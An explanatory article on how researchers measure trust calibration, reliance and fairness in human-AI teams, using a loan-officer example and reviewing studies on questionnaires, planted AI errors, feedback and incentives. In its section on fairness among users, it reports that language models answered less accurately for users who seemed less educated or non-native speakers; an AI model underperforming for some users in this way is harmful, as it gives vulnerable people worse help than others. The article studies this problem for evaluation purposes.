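# How trust calibration and fairness are measured in human-AI teams

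## What trust calibration and fairness mean in a human-AI team

A human-AI team is one or more people and one or more AI systems that together produce a decision or a piece of work. Doctors read scans with the help of such systems, and some judges see a computed risk score before they rule on parole. Researchers who evaluate these teams mostly ask whether the person's trust in the system matches how good the system is (trust calibration) and whether the team's final decisions treat groups of people fairly.

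Suppose a loan officer at a bank opens an application and sees, next to the applicant's income and debts, an AI system's recommendation to approve or refuse. The officer makes the decision. She is the user of the system, and the applicant, who does not use it, is the decision subject.

### Trust, reliance and reliability

Reliability is how often the system is right on a given set of cases. If 80 of 100 recommendations are right, its reliability on those cases is 80%, but it may well be different on other applications. Trust is the officer's reported belief or attitude about how far she can depend on the system. Reliance is whether she follows, rejects or checks its advice.

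*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that much of the field still builds on, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. A student paid a flat fee to play a loan officer in an experiment does not meet the last condition, because they lose nothing when a loan goes bad. *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux, 2021) surveyed 83 papers with experiments on trust and found that the protocols did not fully incorporate vulnerability, positive expectations and attitude, so some of the studies may have measured something other than trust.

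How much a person trusts a system does not fully determine how much they rely on it. Lee and See use a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions and intentions shape behaviour, but other factors can intervene along the way. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, while the officer may think poorly of the system but follow it anyway because forty files are due by five o'clock.

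*Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment* (Daly, 2002) reports a laboratory example of this second pattern. Forty participants worked in a simulated military command post, where they could accept software recommendations or do the targeting by hand. Half of them saw signs of information warfare in the scenario, and their average trust fell from about 5 to about 3.5 on a six-point scale. Ten of these twenty participants had roughly two and a half times the task load of the other ten. Trust was similarly low in both groups (3.38 under high load, 3.54 under low load), yet the high-load group accepted 62% of the recommendations and the low-load group 42%. Among participants who saw no signs of information warfare, acceptance was almost the same at both load levels (84% and 82%).

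With ten people in each group, the 20-point difference was barely statistically significant. Trust also correlated with acceptance at 0.68 across all forty participants. Still, someone who read only the questionnaire answers would have predicted the same behaviour from two groups that behaved quite differently.

Later work on time pressure is consistent with this. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in pathology images with AI advice. Under time pressure, their average reliance rose from 0.49 to 0.55, on a scale where 1 means total alignment with the advice, while their confidence in their own estimates barely changed (3.65 and 3.63 out of 5). These are raw averages over 560 estimates, so they are only weak evidence. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that people under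 time pressure followed wrong advice more often when the AI's answer appeared first, and that those who had once worked under pressure behaved much the same after it ended.

Relying on an AI without trusting it can be reasonable. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) points out that relying on an AI that does a task worse than the person would can be sensible if it frees the person for something more important. Because people can rely on an AI they don't trust, an evaluator needs both a measure of stated trust, usually a questionnaire, and a record of what people did with the advice.

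### Misuse, disuse and calibration

The terms for poorly calibrated trust come from research on automation in cockpits, ships and factories. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished the use of automation from its misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is over-reliance, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the people around it and leave the operator with whatever tasks remain.

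Lee and See give two real examples. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. By contrast, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers, which limited their benefit.

Parasuraman and Riley write that false alarms often cause disuse, and they trace many false alarms to designers who ignore how rare the target event is. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 loan applications are fraudulent, and a detector flags 90% of the fraudulent applications and 5% of the honest ones. It will raise 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so nearly three in four alarms will be false. An officer who learns to ignore this detector will miss frauds, but ignoring it is a reasonable response to so many false alarms.

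Lee and See asked what kind of trust would make misuse and disuse less likely. They use three properties to describe how well trust matches a system's capability.

*Calibration* is how closely a person's trust in a system matches the system's capability. If the loan system is right 80% of the time, an officer who thinks it is right 95% of the time overtrusts it, and one who thinks it is right 60% of the time distrusts it.

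*Resolution* is how finely trust follows differences in capability. Suppose the bank runs three scoring models with reliabilities of 60%, 75% and 90%, and the officer's trust in them is 74%, 75% and 76%. Her average trust matches the models' average reliability, but her resolution is very poor because her trust varies by only 2 points while reliability varies by 30.

*Specificity* is the degree to which a person's trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. An officer with high functional specificity trusts the income check and doubts the fraud check. One with high temporal specificity lowers her trust in the week after an interest-rate shock unlike any in the model's training data.

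### Right on average and right case by case

Calibration in the narrow sense compares a person's overall level of trust with the system's overall accuracy, and the two can match even when the person's trust is off in almost every individual case. Suppose half the bank's applicants are salaried and half are self-employed. The system is right on 95% of the salaried files and 65% of the self-employed ones, or 80% overall. An officer named Ana puts her trust at 80% for every file. Her colleague Ben puts his at 90% for salaried applicants and 60% for the self-employed.

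Ana is perfectly calibrated on average but 15 points off on every file. Ben's trust averages 75%, so he looks slightly distrustful, but he is never more than 5 points off. Suppose that each of them, working alone, is right 75% of the time on either kind of file. Ana trusts the system more than herself on every file, so she always follows it and is right 80% of the time. Ben follows it on salaried files and decides the rest himself. He is right on 95% of the salaried half and 75% of the other half, or 85% overall, so he makes better decisions than Ana even though his average trust is less accurate.

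This is why much recent work focuses more on discernment, the ability to tell the AI's right advice from its wrong advice, than on the overall level of trust. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance, which means recognising which advice is right and acting on it. In this usage, over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. They warn against measuring appropriate reliance by agreement with the AI. A person who accepts everything from a highly accurate system will score well but may only be complying.

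People who tend to trust automation are not necessarily worse at noticing when it fails. Lee and See report a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which, when the automation's reliability was constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while those who scored lower caught 18.7%.

Even good case-by-case trust may not improve a team's performance. The National Academies note that the evidence on this is conflicting, and one reason they report is that calibration makes no difference when the person and the machine do well and badly on the same cases. If Ben were himself right on only 65% of self-employed files, and got the same ones wrong as the system, knowing where the system is weak would not help him.

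### Fairness to the people decided about

Fairness in this field usually means that the team's final decisions treat groups of decision subjects, such as applicants, alike. To measure it, researchers compute rates for each group and compare them. The difference between two groups in such a rate is the group gap.

The table shows the final decisions on 100 applicants from each of two groups. No real bank learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, but here we assume that we know.

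| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 72 | 48 |
| Approved, would default | 5 | 8 |
| Refused, would repay | 8 | 12 |
| Refused, would default | 15 | 32 |

With approval as the "positive" decision, four rates follow.

| Rate | How to compute it | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | approved ÷ all applicants | 77/100 = 77% | 56/100 = 56% | 21 points |
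| False positive rate | approved defaulters ÷ all defaulters | 5/20 = 25% | 8/40 = 20% | 5 points |
| False negative rate | refused repayers ÷ all repayers | 8/80 = 10% | 12/60 = 20% | 10 points |
| Share of positive decisions that are right | approved repayers ÷ all approved | 72/77 = 94% | 48/56 = 86% | 8 points |

A creditworthy applicant from group B is twice as likely to be refused as one from group A, which looks like a stricter standard for B. But loans to group B default more often, which a critic could call evidence of a laxer standard for B.

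Several well-known definitions of fairness require one or more of these gaps to be zero. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) describes three. Demographic parity requires equal approval rates. Equality of opportunity requires that qualified people have the same chance of approval in each group, which means equal false negative rates. Equalized odds requires both equal false negative rates and equal false positive rates. When the groups differ in the share of members who would repay, equal error rates generally don't produce equal approval rates. If group B had exactly the same error rates as group A, its approval rate would rise only to 64%, still 13 points below group A's.

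The meaning of a false positive also depends on which decision counts as positive. In their study of parole, Daish and colleagues follow earlier work in treating *denial* as positive, because it goes with a prediction of re-offending. A false positive is therefore a person who stays in prison but would not have re-offended. In the loan table, a false positive is a person who gets a loan and defaults. Readers who assume that "false positive rate" means the same thing across studies can get the direction of the harm backwards.

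All these rates describe the officer's final decisions. The AI's recommendations have their own gap between groups, and an officer who overrides them more readily for one group than for the other can make the gap in final decisions wider or narrower than the gap in the recommendations.

### Two other meanings of fairness

Papers on human-AI teams also use the word for two things that have little to do with applicants.

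One kind of fairness is fairness among users, since two officers may get different help from the same system. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), three language models of the time answered test questions less accurately for users who seemed less educated or seemed to be non-native English speakers, and accuracy dropped most for users who seemed to be both. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) looked for the features of language behind such gaps. They used an AI to translate real Chinese prompts into English at controlled levels of fluency and sent a sample of 5,000 to 34 open-weight models. Each additional point on a four-point scale for a single aspect of fluency, such as content or spelling, was associated with an increase of 0.04 to 0.14 points in answer quality on a five-point scale. For comparison, a tenfold increase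 in model size was associated with an increase of only about 0.21 points. The exact sizes deserve some caution because the prompts only imitate non-native writers and the scores came from an AI judge that agreed only moderately with human raters.

This kind of unfairness also affects trust calibration. If a system is less reliable for some users, a single published accuracy figure will lead those users to overtrust it, even if they match their trust exactly to the figure.

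Users can also differ in how free they feel to use an AI's help. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports an experiment in which minority participants used the AI less when others could observe them, and their final accuracy fell by 4 percentage points. When nobody was watching, Asian participants had used it most and with the best results. The study describes the result as only suggestive, and it found no significant difference by gender or age.

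The other meaning of fairness, which comes mostly from robotics, is the fair sharing of work or resources among human teammates. For example, if the bank's system also hands out files to Ana and Ben, it may or may not be fair to give each the same number. *Encouraging Human Interaction with Robot Teams* (2022) separates equality of allocation, an equal number of subtasks, from equality of effort. *Fairness and Bias in Robot Learning* (2022) describes both equality of workload, which ignores the type of task and people's capabilities, and equality of capability.

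*Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams* (Chang, Baraka and colleagues, 2025) defines a score for capability-based fairness. Each person's skill, from 0 to 1, is added up over the tasks they receive, and the difference between two people's totals is divided by half the number of tasks. If Ana gets four files of a kind she handles at 0.9 and Ben gets four that he handles at 0.5, the score is (3.6 − 2.0) ÷ 4 = 0.4, where zero would be even. In a first trial with six participants, scores like this one, computed from skills and preferences, did not reliably match what people on the team felt was fair. An earlier study found that capability-based fairness did match the judgment of an outside observer such as a supervisor.

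In *Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates*, Claure, Chen and colleagues (2019) defined fairness as a guaranteed minimum share of a resource. Pairs of players shared a game of Tetris while an algorithm chose who controlled the next blocks, guaranteeing each player at least 25%, 33% or 50% of the turns. The weaker players trusted the system significantly more when guaranteed 33% of the turns than when guaranteed 25%, and the researchers saw no loss in team scores from the fairer splits. So in a team with several people, how fairly the system treats them can affect their trust in it, regardless of its reliability.

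### The order of work

An evaluator first defines which decision the team makes, whose fairness is at issue and what "trust" will mean. Vereschak and colleagues start the same way in their example evaluation of a college admissions system. The evaluator then chooses the cases, participants and comparison groups, and makes sure the participants have something at stake. The next step is to measure stated trust and reliance separately, along with how well people can tell good advice from bad. The evaluator then measures gaps between groups in the final decisions, first in the laboratory and then, if the team is already at work, in real records, where many outcomes are missing. An evaluator who has invented a new measure also has to check that it captures something existing measures do not.

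## Designing the study: task, AI errors, participants and comparison groups

An experiment on a human-AI team usually gives people a series of cases, shows them an AI's advice and records what they decide. Suppose the bank wants to test its loan system this way before all its officers start using it. The cases can be old loans that customers have since repaid or defaulted on. The bank still has to decide what to compare the officers' results with, when to show the advice, how often the AI should be wrong, what to tell the officers about it, and whom to recruit and how to pay them.

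### What to compare the team with

The bank needs three results on the same cases: how often the officers are right alone, how often the AI is right alone, and how often the officers are right with the AI's advice. Researchers call each condition an arm of the experiment. Many studies leave out the AI-alone arm, and then nobody can tell whether the person adds anything to the AI.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that used the same interface, the same participant pool and equally accurate AI systems for several tasks, two of which produced very different results.

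| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

With birds, the human-AI team was more accurate than either people or the AI alone. With hotel reviews, the team was less accurate than the AI alone, even though the AI raised people's accuracy by 14 points, compared with 9 points for birds. Without an AI-alone comparison, the hotel-review team would therefore look like the bigger success.

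The example comes from a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) in *Nature Human Behaviour*. It covers 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which reported results for people alone, AI alone and the two together. It uses Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. On average, the human-AI teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

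Results varied a great deal around these averages. Where people alone were better than the AI, the team on average beat both people alone and the AI alone (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, the team on average did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the analysis found no overall effect in either direction for the newer studies, from 2022 and 2023.

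The same researchers published an update in *AutoAnalysis* in October 2026 that covers only generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They had AI agents find the studies and extract the numbers, which gave them 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Human-AI teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18).

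The second figure rests on 171 effect sizes, about 9% of the total, because the other experiments had no result for the AI alone. The experiments that had one may differ from the rest. The researchers also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so the figure is probably less certain than its interval suggests.

Even if the AI turns out to be better on average, the bank may have good reasons to keep its officers. The law may require a person to decide, in which case the comparison with people alone is more useful. Officers may also catch a few very expensive errors, which would hardly show in an average accuracy figure.

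### Advice at once or after a first answer

In a two-step design, the officer decides alone, then sees the AI's advice and gives a final answer. Alternatively, the officer sees the advice together with the application. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies in their review used a two-step design and 4 showed the advice from the start (some did both).

The main reason to have participants answer both before and after seeing the AI's advice is to measure what the advice changed. If a loan officer sees the advice immediately and agrees with it, researchers can't tell whether she followed it or would have reached the same decision anyway. But real loan officers rarely work in two steps. Their bank's software shows the recommendation next to the applicant's income, and people who have already committed to an answer may weigh advice differently from people who haven't.

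People learn from the AI during a study, so their first answers can't fully replace a separate human-alone group, though using them saves recruiting one. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues found this learning in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), where 46 people diagnosed fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever from ten symptoms, in 120 two-step trials. The advice came from a model with balanced training data in half of the trials, and from a model trained on about nine times as many dengue cases as cold and influenza cases combined in the rest.

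With the dengue-heavy model, participants' first answers drifted towards dengue over the session, even though they gave these answers before seeing the model's advice on each patient. The researchers added this analysis after registering their plan, so it is exploratory. Still, first answers late in the session partly reflect the AI's earlier advice, so a separate group that never sees the AI is a safer baseline.

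Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) avoided the problem in another way in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, an experiment on lie detection. Participants gave all their first answers before they heard that an AI was involved, then went through the cases again with its advice.

### How often the AI should be wrong

Seven of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review used a simulated AI instead of a working system. This lets researchers choose exactly which cases get wrong advice, but the invented mistakes may not resemble real ones. The bank's system is often wrong about self-employed applicants, and an officer like Ben can learn this. If researchers scatter mistakes at random over the files, officers have no such pattern to learn, and the study will be a poor measure of how well they could spot the real system's errors.

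A real AI may make too few mistakes to study. Suppose the evaluator wants to know how often officers keep a right answer when the AI advises against it. In N trials with an AI of accuracy a, the advice is wrong in N(1 − a) of them. If h is the share of these in which the officer's own first answer is right, the number of trials that can show whether she keeps it is

N(1 − a)h

The table gives the numbers for h = 0.65.

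| AI accuracy | Wrong advice in 40 trials | Officer right at first, AI wrong | Trials needed for 6.5 such cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 13 | 20 |
| 75% | 10 | 6.5 | 40 |
| 90% | 4 | 2.6 | 100 |
| 97% | 1.2 | 0.8 | 333 |

Even with 6.5 cases, one changed answer moves an officer's score by about 15 points. With an AI that is right 97% of the time, the average officer has less than one case. If every officer gets a random draw of files, about 45% will have no cases, and the evaluator can't give them a score. Many studies have fewer than 40 trials. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) found a median of 30 trials in the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis.

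Cases in which the AI is right and the officer is wrong are more common. If officers are wrong on 35% of the files that the AI gets right, 40 trials with the 97% accurate system will include about 14 such cases. The study can then measure fairly well whether people accept good advice, but it can hardly measure whether they resist bad advice.

One remedy is to run more trials, but at half a minute each, 333 trials take nearly three hours, and tired officers may behave differently from fresh ones. Recruiting more people gives a more precise group average but not more precise individual scores. If everyone sees the same 40 files and the AI is wrong on only one or two of them, the results of even a thousand people still depend on those errors. It is better to give each person a different set of files drawn from a large pool.

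The other remedy is to plant errors by choosing cases so that wrong advice is more common than in real use. Von Felten and colleagues took 30 right and 30 wrong predictions from each of their models, so the errors were ones the models really made. With h = 0.65, this would give about 20 useful cases per person and model.

Planting errors in an AI's advice changes the accuracy that trust should match. The two diagnosis models were right on 81.9% and 73.2% of the test data, while the advice in the experiment was right exactly half the time. A participant who ends the session believing that the balanced model is right half the time has correctly estimated the accuracy of the advice she saw, but her estimate is 32 points below the model's accuracy on the test data. An evaluator who plants errors should therefore compare stated trust with accuracy on the cases the person saw, and not present the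 result as trust in the system at its normal error rate.

For final decisions, a partial correction is possible. Suppose officers end up right on 90% of files with right advice and on 40% of files with wrong advice. In a session with half of each, they are right 65% of the time. For a system that is right 82% of the time, the estimate is

0.82 × 90% + 0.18 × 40% = 81%

This assumes that officers would treat the advice the same way if they saw fewer errors, which is doubtful because people tend to lose confidence in an AI after seeing it fail. An evaluator could instead run a first block of trials at the system's normal error rate, ask about trust, and then run a second block with the planted errors.

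Choosing cases by whether the AI got them wrong can also make the task harder for people. The lie-detection experiment used transcripts of the 1950s television show *To Tell the Truth*, in which three contestants claim to be the same person and two are lying. The language model GPT-4 had picked the real person in 56% of 132 transcripts. The researchers used its actual guesses to build three "advisors" with five transcripts each. The first advisor was right on one transcript, the second on two and the third on three.

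Random guessing would be right a third of the time. Before seeing any advice, participants were right on 28% of the weakest advisor's transcripts, compared with 41% and 37% of the other two advisors' transcripts. Each set had only five transcripts, so this could be chance, but people and the AI could also find the same cases hard. Either way, a difference between two of these advisors may come partly from the transcripts.

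### What to tell people about the AI

The bank could tell its officers how accurate the system is or leave them to find out. Bhattacharya and colleagues tested the effect of disclosing accuracy by giving half of their 545 participants the AI advisor's exact score on the five transcripts. The table shows how often people switched to the AI's guess, as a share of all transcripts, and how much their accuracy changed between first and final answers.

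| AI right on | Switched, score hidden | Switched, score shown | Change in accuracy, hidden | Change in accuracy, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22% | 14% | −5 points | +0.4 points |
| 2 of 5 | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 3 of 5 | 25% | 23% | +10 points | +10 points |

People who did not know the score switched about equally often for all three advisors. Whichever advisor they had, they said they expected the AI to be right on about three transcripts in five. This explains why knowing the true score made little difference to switching for the best advisor and reduced it for the other two.

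The experiment is less convincing on whether the information improved decisions. With the weakest advisor, accuracy fell 5 points, from about 31% to 26%, among people who did not know the score. It stayed at about 25% among those who did, but they had started from a lower level.

The study should show officers an accuracy figure if the bank plans to show them one in daily use. If the study is meant to examine how officers form their own opinion of the system, it should withhold the figure and give them enough trials to form one.

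The timing of questions about trust also matters. In smaller extra groups, the researchers asked people to estimate the AI's accuracy before they could switch, and paid them for a correct estimate. Asking earlier hardly changed the estimates, but it did change switching among people with the weakest advisor. Evaluators who measure both trust and reliance should be cautious about putting the trust questions first.

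Participants need more information than accuracy alone. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can call decisions biased only if participants had enough information to work out the best decision. Participants need to know how common each outcome is and how it relates to what they see on the screen, unless the screen gives them the probability directly. They also need to know how the researchers will score their answers.

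Suppose participants earn $1 for approving a good loan, lose $4 for approving a bad one and get nothing for refusing. They should approve only when repayment is more than 80% likely, so they should refuse an applicant who is 75% likely to repay. If the researchers count every refusal of someone who would have repaid as an error, participants who did what the payment encouraged will look too cautious. Hullman and colleagues reviewed 39 studies that reported flawed decisions with AI advice and found that only 10 gave participants enough information in at least one condition.

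The diagnosis experiment shows how this can affect a result. It partly studied base-rate neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to how common something is. Participants read that colds were the most common disease and that dengue was very rare in Europe. When the AI was right and they were wrong, they corrected 55% of their errors with the balanced model and 12% with the dengue-heavy one. When the AI was wrong and they were right, they kept 58% of their answers with the balanced model and 75% with the dengue-heavy one. Von Felten and colleagues conclude that unbalanced training data leads people to ignore good advice along with bad.

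However, the cases for the balanced model were spread evenly over the three diseases, and those for the other model included even more dengue. A participant who believed the instructions would often reject a correct diagnosis of dengue, and the researchers would count this as under-reliance. Believing the instructions may explain some of the 88% of errors that people failed to correct.

### Whether to give feedback

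Researchers can also tell participants the right answer after each decision. Berger and colleagues found that only 10 of the 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis did this in any condition, and that the typical study had no practice trials either. They argue that such studies understate how well human-AI teams could perform, because people can hardly learn when to trust an AI if they never find out when it was wrong.

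In their re-analysis, teams that got feedback did slightly better than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone (g = 0.12), and teams without feedback did slightly worse (g = −0.17), though the difference was uncertain. The difference was larger where the AI explained its advice (g = 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). This may be because an explanation can make wrong advice more persuasive until people have learned to check it. But the figure of 0.30 comes from only 24 effect sizes, and none of the studies tested feedback by giving it to some participants and not others, so other differences between the studies may explain the result.

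Feedback also has drawbacks. Trust will change during the session, so an average over all trials mixes early and late behaviour. Only three of the ten studies with feedback looked at how people's use of the AI changed over time. Hullman and colleagues also warn that people learn very little from one trial, so those who learn only from feedback need many trials. In 40 trials with a system that is 97% accurate, an officer will see about one error, which is not enough to learn where the system is weak.

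Real loan officers get feedback on their decisions only months or years later, and never on the applicants they refused. A study that gives instant feedback on every file shows how good the team could become with training, while one without it is closer to the officers' first weeks with the system.

### Pay and stakes

Vereschak and colleagues advise giving participants something to lose, which researchers mostly try to do with money. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies with crowdworkers (people who do short online tasks for pay). Of these, 52 mentioned a bonus, most often for accuracy, and 8 did not mention pay at all. Researchers mostly set the amounts by rule of thumb.

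It is unclear how much the bonuses achieve. Few studies have deliberately varied the amount. Kaur and colleagues cite one of these in which rewards affected over-reliance, and another in which the amount at stake had no effect on lay people's trust, at least within the small range tested. The tasks were too different to compare the results directly.

The form of the bonus may matter as much as its size. One study in the review paid $5 to anyone whose accuracy was above 65%. If the AI in such a study is right 80% of the time, people can earn the whole bonus by accepting all its answers, so they have no financial reason to look for its mistakes. Another study gave a small reward for each right answer and took away a small amount for each wrong one, so every file affected what people earned.

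A two-step design should reward accuracy in the first answer as much as in the final one. Otherwise, part of any improvement could come from people trying harder the second time. Participants in the lie-detection experiment got $0.75 for each first guess, right or wrong, but could win $3 if their final guess on a randomly chosen transcript was right. They also earned more for being confident and right, so they had some reason to try from the start.

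### Lay people or professionals

Novices were the participants in 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review. Novices are cheap and easy to recruit. The average study had about 309 participants, and most evaluators could not recruit that many loan officers or radiologists. Novices are also the right people to test for some systems. Von Felten and colleagues chose lay participants partly because ordinary people use symptom checkers at home.

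It is less clear that results from novices carry over to a tool meant for experts. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant difference between types of participant, but in the 2026 update crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did. Neither comparison is an experiment, and crowdworkers, besides having less expertise than professionals, may also do different tasks.

Novices also start with fewer right answers than professionals, so they have fewer chances to keep a right answer when the AI's advice is wrong. People who are right 55% of the time on a yes-or-no question, as with the hotel reviews, are close to guessing, so they have little basis for telling the AI's good advice from its bad advice. Professionals might do much better with the same system, or they might be overconfident and reject good advice.

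The bank could use crowdworkers to check whether its instructions and screens make sense, then test the system with a smaller group of its own officers, each reviewing many files. It will need even more files if it also wants to compare groups of applicants, because the AI's few errors will be split between those groups.

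## Measuring stated trust and comparing it with reliability

### The main questionnaires

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. The most common one in AI research is a list of twelve statements that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automated systems in general. In the bank's study, officers would rate how well each statement describes the loan system, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five statements are negative, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". The other seven are positive, such as "The system is reliable" and "I can trust the system". To get a single score, the evaluator subtracts each answer to a negative statement from 8 and averages all twelve numbers.

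The scale is popular despite weaknesses in how it was developed. According to the expert review in the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires for research on robots and automation, it meets only 6 of 13 guidelines. Jian and colleagues did not define trust. They had people rate single words during development, and it is unclear whether they ever tested the final statements. One of the positive statements is "I am familiar with the system", so an officer who has used a bad system for years gets a higher trust score for being familiar with it.

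Körber's 2019 Trust in Automation questionnaire is based on a definition of trust as a user's willingness to be vulnerable to a system's actions because they expect it to do something important for them. HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) lists its 19 statements, which include "The system works reliably", "The developers take my well-being seriously" and "I already know similar systems". They form six subscales: the system's competence, how understandable it is, the developers' intentions, familiarity, the person's general tendency to trust automation, and trust in this system. The evaluator reverses the scores for negative statements such as "The system reacts unpredictably" and averages each subscale separately.

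Separate averages would show the bank whether its officers think the system is competent but doubt the company that made it. But Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, surveyed 96 papers on attempts to calibrate people's trust and found that few analysed the parts of trust separately, even when their questionnaire allowed it.

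Scales with twelve or nineteen statements are too long to answer every few minutes. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) shortens the Jian scale to three statements, about whether the person feels confident in the AI, finds it reliable and can trust it, and averages the answers. In two experiments with 362 participants in total, people read about an assistant that performed well or badly, or that showed high or low integrity. Participants gave the better assistant clearly higher scores on both the short and full versions. But all three statements come from the positive half of the original, so the short version cannot measure distrust separately.

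Other researchers have written new questionnaires for language models, and these disagree about how many dimensions trust has:

- *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness* has eight statements, on matters such as truthfulness and privacy, which formed one dimension among 752 British users.
- De Duro, Veltri and Golino (2025), in *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models*, ended up with six statements and two dimensions in a sample of 1,000 Americans.
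- *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) has ten statements and three dimensions: usefulness, relationship and transparency.
- *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) has four dimensions, one of which is perceived risk.

Some disagreement is to be expected because the usual method, factor analysis, groups statements that people answer in similar ways, so it can find a dimension of perceived risk only if the questionnaire asks about risk. There is more agreement about benevolence (meaning well) and integrity (being honest and principled). Theories of trust between people distinguish the two, but neither the Chinese scale nor the four-dimensional one has them as separate dimensions. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), which tested an older eleven-statement scale, also had to merge them.

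An evaluator is usually better off using an existing questionnaire than writing a new one, because the scores can be compared with those of other studies if the wording stays the same. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that more than half of publications change the wording of the questionnaires they borrow, and notes that researchers rarely check whether the altered version still works.

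### Whether trust and distrust are opposites

Researchers who report a single score on the Jian scale assume that distrust is just the lack of trust. Jian and colleagues had reason to think so, because trust and distrust were almost perfectly negatively correlated in their data (−0.95 to −0.96).

Scharowski and colleagues tested this assumption on AI with 1,485 Americans. Each participant watched two videos, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car, and filled in the scale after each. The AI worked well in one video and failed in the other. The failing chatbot claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000, and the failing car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian.

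Trust and distrust correlated at −0.70, well short of a perfect −1, and a model with two dimensions fitted the answers better than a model with one. One fit index rose from 0.887 to 0.952, meeting the researchers' target of at least 0.95. Another improved from 0.157 to 0.103 but still missed their target of less than 0.06. The researchers advise averaging answers to the five negative statements into a distrust score and answers to the seven positive ones into a trust score, and never combining the two scores.

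*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* also found two dimensions, in studies with 270 people each, but kept the single score because people answered all twelve statements consistently. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this consistency with a maximum of 1, was 0.94. This is weak evidence that the scale measures one thing, since two strongly correlated dimensions would also produce a high alpha.

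A better argument for one dimension is that the wording of the statements could have produced the second. All the trust statements are worded positively and all the distrust statements negatively, and some people misread negative statements or tend to give high ratings to everything. Both research teams accept that this is possible. Scharowski and colleagues reply that trust and distrust also go with different emotions. Positive feelings correlated at 0.41 with trust but only −0.17 with distrust, while negative feelings correlated at 0.46 with distrust but only −0.32 with trust. But people who give high ratings to everything would also produce this pattern, because their answers raise every correlation, making positive ones stronger and negative ones weaker. The question will probably stay open until someone tests a scale with positive and negative wording for both trust and distrust.

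In the meantime, reporting separate scores for trust and distrust is safer. Suppose a new officer knows almost nothing about the loan system and rates every item low, averaging 2 for trust and 2.2 for distrust. An experienced colleague has seen the system do well on salaried applicants and badly on self-employed ones, and averages 4 for trust and 5 for distrust. The single combined score is 3.6 for both. The bank should give the new officer some practice with the system, but the experienced officer's distrust may be a reason to fix the system.

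### Why 5 out of 7 is not a percentage

Suppose an officer's trust score is 5 out of 7 and the system is right 80% of the time. These numbers don't show whether she trusts the system too little, because she wasn't asked to estimate how often it is right. Converting her score to a percentage doesn't supply that estimate, and the result depends on the method. Dividing 5 by 7 gives 71%, while on a scale that starts at 1, a score of 5 is 67% of the way from the bottom to the top.

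The chatbot videos show how converting a trust score into a perceived accuracy rate can mislead. The good chatbot answered its basic questions correctly, and its average trust score was 4.57, or 60% of the way up the scale. This probably doesn't mean that viewers thought it was right only 60% of the time. They may have doubted that it could handle harder questions, or found it odd to rate a chatbot on whether it "provides security".

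A questionnaire can still show whether people trust one system more than another. According to Wischnewski and colleagues, researchers have most often measured calibration by giving people systems of high and low reliability and checking whether they trust the more reliable one more. This method can't detect when people rank the two systems correctly but trust both far too much.

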